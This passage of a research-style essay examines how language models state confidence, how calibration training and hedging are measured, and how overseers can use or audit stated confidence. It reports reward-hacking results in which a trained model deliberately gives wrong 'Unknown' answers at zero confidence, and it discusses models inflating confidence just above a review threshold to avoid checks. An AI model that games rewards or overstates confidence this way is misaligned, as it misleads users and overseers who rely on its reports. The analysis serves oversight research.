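On some moves, the evidence was insufficient and the agent had itself listed several possible answers. Before training, the agents answered anyway on 3 to 68% of these moves, depending on the model and task. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2%. Accuracy also rose, because the agents more often waited until they had enough evidence.

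However, the agents' stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate than before, and about 45% of their answers still came too early. In many of these cases, the agents had probably narrowed their beliefs to one answer too soon, since they rarely answered while still listing several.

An agent could reach this kind of agreement by writing down a single answer whenever it was about to stop. Sin and colleagues found some evidence that their trained agents did not do this. In situations that both the trained and untrained agents reached, the trained ones were less likely to narrow their beliefs too early.

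### Changing the action to fit a bad number

In the quiz example, a model states 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time, and it leaves the question blank. A developer who rewarded only agreement between stated confidence and action would reward the model equally for lowering its number to 0.7 and for answering, even though answering would lose it half a point on average.

When a model's probability and its action conflict, training on the model's own beliefs always keeps the probability and changes the action. Suppose a model gives the struggling student a 0.05 chance of dropping out when the true chance is 0.4. The training method used by Yamin and colleagues would teach it to withhold support, which has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, while offering support has an expected loss of 0.6 × 100 = 60. If the untrained model tended to offer support in such cases, training would make it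 more coherent but make its decisions worse.

A model can even change its answer to fit a low number. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training Qwen2.5-3B with badly designed rewards. One of them doubled the Brier penalty in RLCR. An honest attempt with a chance p of being right then earns at best:

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model scores higher if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, which scores 0. The table shows accuracy on questions about several paragraphs of text, after the researchers had removed some of the paragraphs.

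| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost 16% of its correct answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as expected if it gave up mainly on questions it was likely to get wrong. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of maths problems but hardly changed on another, so a bad reward doesn't always have this effect.

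Some of the trained model's replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Such a reply is perfectly calibrated if the grader marks it wrong, and it is consistent with a decision not to rely on the answer. A test of whether the model's confidence agrees with its actions would therefore miss unnecessary "Unknown" replies unless it also measured how many questions the model could have answered.

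### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

Most users see words such as "probably" and no number at all. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured whether this language fits a model's own uncertainty, whatever the correct answer is. They call a reply faithful if it sounds as certain as the model is:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

A reply's faithfulness is the average of 1 − |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores how decisive each claim sounds from 0 to 1. Confidence is the share of 20 further replies that are consistent with the claim. If 12 of the 20 agree with the answer 1848, a flat "1848" has a faithfulness of 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. Adding a "probably" that lowers the decisiveness to 0.7 would raise the faithfulness to 0.9.

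The overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5. Without special instructions, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 on ten sets of questions. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the best of several prompts was used for each model and question set.

The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write prompts that describe the model as good at recognising its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging. These prompts raised average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction, with little loss of accuracy. In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting replies to those produced by a simple request for uncertainty.

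It is less clear that the models were hedging in the right places. A model whose confidence varied over the full range from 0 to 1, but which sounded 50% sure of everything, would score 0.75. The paper compares versions of the new prompts on four models, and none of the four scored above 0.75 on trivia questions, so more hedging overall could explain much of the gain.

Liu, Yona and colleagues also report that two methods for matching confidence to correctness reduced faithfulness from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.3. This is weak evidence that the two goals conflict, because one of the methods, which scored 0.10 to 0.17, changes how researchers estimate uncertainty rather than how a model phrases its reply. If the confidence estimates had covered the whole range, no phrasing could have scored below 0.25, so the estimates were probably bunched together.

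The goals can differ, though. If a model wrongly believes that the treaty dates from 1851 and gives that date in all 20 further replies, an unhedged answer of "1851" gets the maximum faithfulness score of 1. On the commitment reading, the model has honestly reported its stance, but that stance may be a poor response to the evidence. A user who relied on it would be just as wrong as if the model had exaggerated its confidence.

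### Whether "likely" keeps its meaning

A word can commit a model to a level of confidence only if the word's meaning stays fairly constant. Models give sensible meanings when asked directly. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) asked 19 models to convert 11 expressions of likelihood into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but tended to give higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

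They also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. Most models gave a number reasonably close to the original, but a few models' answers were indistinguishable from chance.

Models are less consistent when they use these words in their own answers. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured how often seven models were right when they used a particular phrase. For example, on one set of questions GPT-4o called 31 answers "fairly certain" and got 20 of them (65%) right. Using these accuracy rates as the confidence for new questions from the same set gave an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. On other sets the error was 18 points, slightly worse than the 17 points for numbers that the models stated directly. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed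 from set to set, with an average correlation of only 0.21.

These figures test the words as self-predictions, but a model's accuracy can change between subjects even if it uses "likely" for the same degree of belief. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) therefore compares the words with agreement among a model's repeated answers. For 13 models, the agreement associated with a phrase was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same set and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other sets.

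Most of the models ranked phrases fairly consistently across sets, with correlations of about 0.7 or higher. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For Qwen3-1.7B it stayed at about 0.78. In many models, then, a hedge reliably signals some doubt, but the choice between "likely" and "perhaps" adds little information that carries over to another subject.

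Training can improve hedging, but the training target matters, as it does for numerical confidence. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 human ratings of how confident hedged sentences sound and used them to build a small model that converts such sentences into numbers. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to hedge, which improved both calibration and discrimination. They judged the hedges by whether the answers were correct, so the improvement is in self-prediction, although the human ratings tie the hedges to how a listener would interpret them.

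That tie to ordinary usage also matters for commitment. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a researcher with enough data could work out what the word meant, but a user would reasonably think that the model had committed itself to much less.

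## Which reading oversight should require

An overseer, who may be a user, a developer or another program, can use a model's stated confidence to choose which answers to check and how much work to delegate. Both decisions depend on how often the model is right, so they require the stated confidence to be an accurate self-prediction. The overseer can also use it to predict what the model will do next or to question the model's reasons, and these uses require it to be a commitment.

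Suppose that checking an answer costs 1 and always reveals a mistake, and that a mistake nobody catches costs 5. If an answer has a chance p of being right, releasing it unchecked costs 5(1 − p) on average. Checking is cheaper when:

5(1 − p) > 1

This is true when p is below 0.8. In the treaty example, a confidence of 0.9 releases the answer and one of 0.7 sends it for review.

The auditor found that 300 of the 1,000 answers the model gave with 0.9 confidence were wrong. Releasing all 1,000 would cost 1,500, while checking them all would cost 1,000. The overseer should therefore use 0.7 as the probability that such an answer is correct, however strongly the model's recollections support the answer 1848.

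A manager who delegates work needs a forecast before there is any answer to judge. When deciding whether to give an agent 100 software tasks, the manager wants to know how many it will complete, and agents tend to overestimate that number on long tasks.

To predict behaviour, an overseer needs a number that the model acts on. If an agent is 0.95 sure that nobody needs a file, the overseer can expect it to delete the file only if the agent acts on that number. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the share of contracts Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fell to about half by the fifth contract, while its forecasts of success fell much less. An overseer who watched only the forecasts would have missed most of the change.

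Questioning a model's reasons also requires reading its confidence as a commitment. If a historian asks why the model dates the treaty to 1848 with 0.9 confidence, the model can describe what it recalls about the treaty, and the historian can dispute it. If the model can only cite its success rate, the historian has no claim about the treaty to dispute.

### The case for self-prediction

Anyone who has the correct answers can check a self-prediction. The overseer doesn't have to decide whether the model has beliefs, and can replace the model's forecast with a better one from another source.

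The choice of reference class can change the decision, though. Suppose the 700 right answers consist of 425 out of 500 about famous treaties and 275 out of 500 about obscure ones. An overseer who counts only answers about famous treaties (0.85) would let a new one through unchecked, while an overseer who counts all the answers (0.7) would send it for review. The narrower class describes the answer better but provides fewer cases. With only 20 earlier answers about famous treaties, a rate of 0.85 would have a standard error of about 0.08, too large to show that the true rate is above 0.8. A developer who wanted fewer checks could also pick whichever class had the best record.

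For a new task, the overseer has no track record to consult. The model can still make a forecast, but when Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict P(IK) on trivia, its forecasts were far too low on story completion. Self-prediction is therefore least reliable when the overseer has no other evidence.

A success rate may also give the overseer little information about a particular answer. A model that states 0.7 for all 1,000 answers is calibrated, but the overseer has to check every answer, at a cost of 1,000. The equally calibrated model from the earlier example stated 0.9 for half of its answers and 0.5 for the other half. The overseer can release the first half, where 50 mistakes cost 250, and check the second half for 500, which lowers the total cost to 750. But both models would meet a requirement for calibration alone.

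Barkan and colleagues also mention a risk of misuse. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict its failures is more useful to an attacker. But an accurate stance on whether a step will work would help the attacker just as much, so this risk isn't a reason to prefer commitment.

### The case for commitment

An overseer can challenge a commitment with reasons. She can ask the model which recollection supports its answer of 1848, or paste in the history book page and see whether its confidence falls. She can do this even when the question is unlike any the model has answered before.

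Reasons can persuade people without helping them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Consistency may also mislead people, who respond more to whether a model's replies are consistent than to whether they are correct, according to the review of earlier work in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Training a model to stand by its stance could therefore lead people to trust it more than they should. It is safer to ask what evidence would change the model's stance, and then look for that evidence, than to ask for a longer explanation.

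Reading confidence as a commitment also lets the overseer treat a mismatch between words and actions as a fault. Suppose a coding agent is 0.95 sure that its change works but declines to install it, although a working change would gain as much as a broken one would lose. At those stakes, it should install any change with more than a 0.5 chance of working. Either the agent doesn't act on the number it stated, or it has a concern that it hasn't mentioned, and the overseer can investigate before anything breaks. Agreement between words and actions is weaker evidence because, as Kumaran found, stated confidence can be a better predictor of whether a model submits an answer than of whether the answer is right.

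A commitment doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, because the overseer can correct it from past records.

### Correcting a commitment from past records

To make the correction, the overseer grades a random sample of past answers and calculates the share that were right at each stated confidence. If 70% of the answers at 0.9 and 85% of those at 0.99 were right, the overseer treats 0.9 as 0.7 and 0.99 as 0.85. Under Roush's rule, Cal, the model would make the same adjustment itself. In the checking example, the overseer would release answers at 0.99 and check those at 0.9.

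The sample must include answers that the overseer released. Someone who marks only the answers sent for review will have no results above 0.8, and will never discover that answers given with 0.9 confidence have an accuracy of only 0.7. Marking 100 random answers given with 0.9 confidence would estimate their accuracy with a standard error of about 0.05, which is usually enough to tell 0.7 from 0.8.

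Correction can't add information that the stated confidence lacks. Kaddour and colleagues consider a system that sends doubtful code to human reviewers and accepts the rest automatically. They corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished work with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past results:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bs)))

Here, s is the stated confidence, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the results. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, and a correction that keeps their order can't improve the AUROC. The corrected numbers would mostly be close to the overall success rate of 35%, so the overseer in the checking example would have to review nearly everything.

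The error of 0.01 is probably also too low. With 100 tasks, the success rate alone has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so such a small error suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks.

A correction can also fail when the tasks change. Suppose the treaty model starts answering questions about ceasefires, and only 60% of its answers at 0.99 are right. The overseer still treats 0.99 as 0.85 and releases these answers, so the average loss is 2 per answer, compared with 1 for checking.

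Even a change in the request can invalidate a correction. For example, GPT's estimates for the same code fell when Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs. A correction fitted to the ordinary request would turn the lower estimates into a lower predicted chance of success, though the code hadn't changed.

Random checks on the new tasks will eventually reveal such problems. Until then, the overseer can still examine the model's reasons. So for most oversight, it seems best to require a commitment from the model and take the success rate from the overseer's own records. An overseer without good records will also need to ask the model for a self-prediction.

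### Asking for both

The two requests need different wording. An overseer could ask for a commitment by writing, "Judging from what you know about this treaty, how likely is it to have been signed in 1848? Give a number you would act on." She could ask for a self-prediction by writing, "If you answered 100 questions about the dates of nineteenth-century treaties, each in a new conversation, how many would you get right?"

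The self-prediction question is about a class of questions because, for a single answer, a coherent model must give the same number on both readings. The overseer should ask for the two numbers in separate conversations, since a model that can see its first number may repeat it.

She can then change the prompt and see whether each number responds as it should:

| Change to the prompt | Confidence in the date | Forecast for 100 questions |
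|---|---|---|
| Add a history book page that gives 1851 | Falls | Stays the same |
| Ask about a much more famous treaty | Rises | Stays the same |
| Add a record of 70% right on such questions | May fall | Moves to about 70 |
| Raise the cost of a mistake | Stays the same | Stays the same |

The history book and the famous treaty are the most useful tests, because only one of the numbers should change. If both change together, the model is probably answering the same question twice. The record is less useful for separating the two numbers, because it may also be a good reason to lower confidence in the date.

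Both questions should ask for a number, because a difference between a phrase and a number could come from the format alone. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it replied in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a numerical rating. Even between two numbers, a difference of nearly 0.10 could come from wording. When *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reworded its request for confidence as a percentage question, the results shifted by less than 0.10 for four of five models.

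The overseer can also look for conflicts between a model's own numbers before checking any dates. If the model's confidence in its answers to 100 treaty questions averages 0.9 but it forecasts only 70 right answers, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

Kaddour and colleagues came close to asking for both when they used the lower of two estimates, a forecast made before the work and a judgement of the finished code. Compared with the judgement alone, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. But taking the lower estimate reduces confidence on average, and almost any reduction helps an overconfident model, so the result doesn't show that the two requests measured different things.

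### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. The wording on uncertainty mostly implies that verbalized confidence is a commitment, though parts require self-prediction.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect the user's behavior. Models should normally use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and give percentages only on request. "I think" presents the answer as the model's stance, but OpenAI recommends it when the model's best guess has a "decent likelihood of being wrong", which is closer to self-prediction.

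One of OpenAI's examples concerns MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a text. The hash of "hello" appears widely on the web, so a model may give it without hedging. For "gremlin", the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. A success rate for hashes in general would give both answers the same confidence, so the model's confidence has to depend on the particular text. But the right reply about "gremlin" also requires the model to have information about its own limits.

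OpenAI also asks for more explicit uncertainty when a mistake could cause serious harm. This makes sense as advice on when to mention a doubt, but it makes hedges harder for an overseer to interpret. If a model hedges more on serious subjects, "I think" may mean that the answer is doubtful or only that the subject is serious. On both readings, the confidence itself should not depend on the stakes.

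The same guidance ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Like the self-prediction reading, this ranking scores confidence by whether the answer is right, but it doesn't alone determine when a model should hedge.

Suppose a model earns 2 points for a confident right answer, 1 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer, −1 for a hedged wrong answer and −5 for a confident wrong answer. To maximize its average score, it should answer confidently when its chance of being right is above 0.8, hedge when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise give no answer. If the points are instead 5, 1, 0, −1 and −2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but the model should never hedge and should answer confidently whenever its chance is above 2/7, or about 0.29. A developer who trains on such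 a ranking therefore has to choose the sizes of the rewards carefully, as well as their order.

Anthropic's wording is closer to the commitment reading. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It calls for Claude's uncertainty about a claim to be calibrated and based on evidence and good reasoning, even where official bodies disagree. "Calibrated" usually refers to observed frequencies, but here Claude's confidence is supposed to follow the evidence. The document also calls for Claude to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has.

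Askell and colleagues also say that Claude shouldn't act in a way that contradicts its completed reasoning. This resembles the link between confidence and action that a commitment requires. Their list of honesty properties doesn't include forecasting one's own success rate, but they compare healthy reliance on AI to reliance on a good encyclopedia, which people have good reason to expect to be accurate. To have good reason to expect the same of Claude, users need evidence of how often it is right, and a record of its answers is an obvious source.

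Both documents describe aims that models may not meet. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow its Model Spec.

### How people use a stated confidence

Users may interpret confidence in ways that fit neither reading. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the response was right. Others took it as the share of the response that was accurate, or as how far the response was based on its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

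These differences affect whether people check the answer. Someone who takes 85% as the chance that the answer is right still has a 15% chance of error to consider, but someone who thinks the system has already verified the answer has no reason to check it.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They were more likely to search online or look at the chatbot's sources.

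The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). People rated the answers' accuracy on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.77 for high-confidence answers and 3.62 for low-confidence ones. This difference is very small if the percentages are meant as probabilities, since in the checking example an answer marked 85% would be released and one marked 30% would be sent for review.

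However, the participants judged a screenshot of somebody else's question, and they didn't have to decide whether to check or use the answer. People may pay more attention to confidence when a mistake would affect them.

When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust fell by an average of 1.4 points. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell more after a confident error. Part of this larger fall may be the loss of the extra trust that high confidence had created.

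In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence indicators may be preferable, because people see following bad advice as worse than ignoring good advice. But caution can also lead to unnecessary checking. Suppose each check counts as a loss of 1 and each wrong answer released counts as a loss of 5. If 1,000 answers each have a 0.9 chance of being right but the model states 0.7, the overseer checks them all and loses 1,000, when releasing them unchecked would lose only 500 on average. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct responses.

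Their other suggestion, to explain what the number means, seems better. A label such as "About 70 of every 100 answers marked like this are right" would give ordinary users the corrected success rate and make them less likely to think the answer had been checked. An expert who can assess the model's reasons would also benefit from seeing its original commitment.

### Incentives to overstate

A model may learn to state high confidence if training rewards completed work and low confidence sends an answer for review or leads to a refusal. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training makes rewarded outputs more common. User ratings could have the same effect. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people rated high-confidence answers as more accurate before they knew which answers were right, so training on such ratings might reward confidence itself.

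A proper scoring rule gives only limited protection against this. Suppose a model pays a Brier penalty multiplied by a weight w, but also receives a bonus g whenever its confidence is at least 0.8 and its answer avoids review. If its true chance p is below 0.8, stating 0.8 adds w(0.8 − p)² to the expected penalty. Overstating therefore pays when:

g > w(0.8 − p)²

With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 1, the model gains by stating 0.8 for any answer whose chance of being correct is between about 0.48 and 0.8. With a weight of 10, the range shrinks to 0.7 to 0.8. A heavier penalty never removes the incentive to overstate just below the threshold, but it restricts overstatement to cases where it does less harm. At p = 0.7, the overseer loses 1.5 on average by releasing an answer, only 0.5 more than by checking it.

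A better reward drops the bonus and gives the model the overseer's own losses, 1 for a review and 5 for an uncaught mistake. The model then does best to seek release only when its chance of being correct is above 0.8. These losses don't reward an exact number, because 0.85 and 0.95 lead to the same decision. Adding a Brier penalty rewards exactness, and both parts of the reward then favour an honest report.

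Scoring released answers requires someone to check them. An overseer could audit a random 5% and multiply the penalties on those answers by 20, which keeps the expected penalty the same as if every answer were checked. The model must not be able to tell which answers will be audited, or it could be honest only about those.

Agreement among models is a poor substitute for these checks. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models predicted whether a task would succeed before work on it began. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

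An audit also has to distinguish a model that overstates its confidence to avoid review from one that is simply overconfident. High confidence on failed tasks isn't enough to tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues' agents gave a 70% or higher chance of success in 62% of their estimates for failed tasks, although the estimates had no consequences in the experiment. Many reports just above the review threshold would be more suspicious, but models also favour round numbers such as 0.8, which could produce the same pattern.

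A better test is to vary the threshold the model is told. The overseer could ask the same questions in every conversation but announce a threshold of 0.8 in some and 0.95 in others, chosen at random. If the model's confidence in the answer 1848 rises from 0.85 to 0.95 when the announced threshold is higher, the model is adjusting its number to avoid review, because the threshold gives it no evidence about the treaty or its own record.
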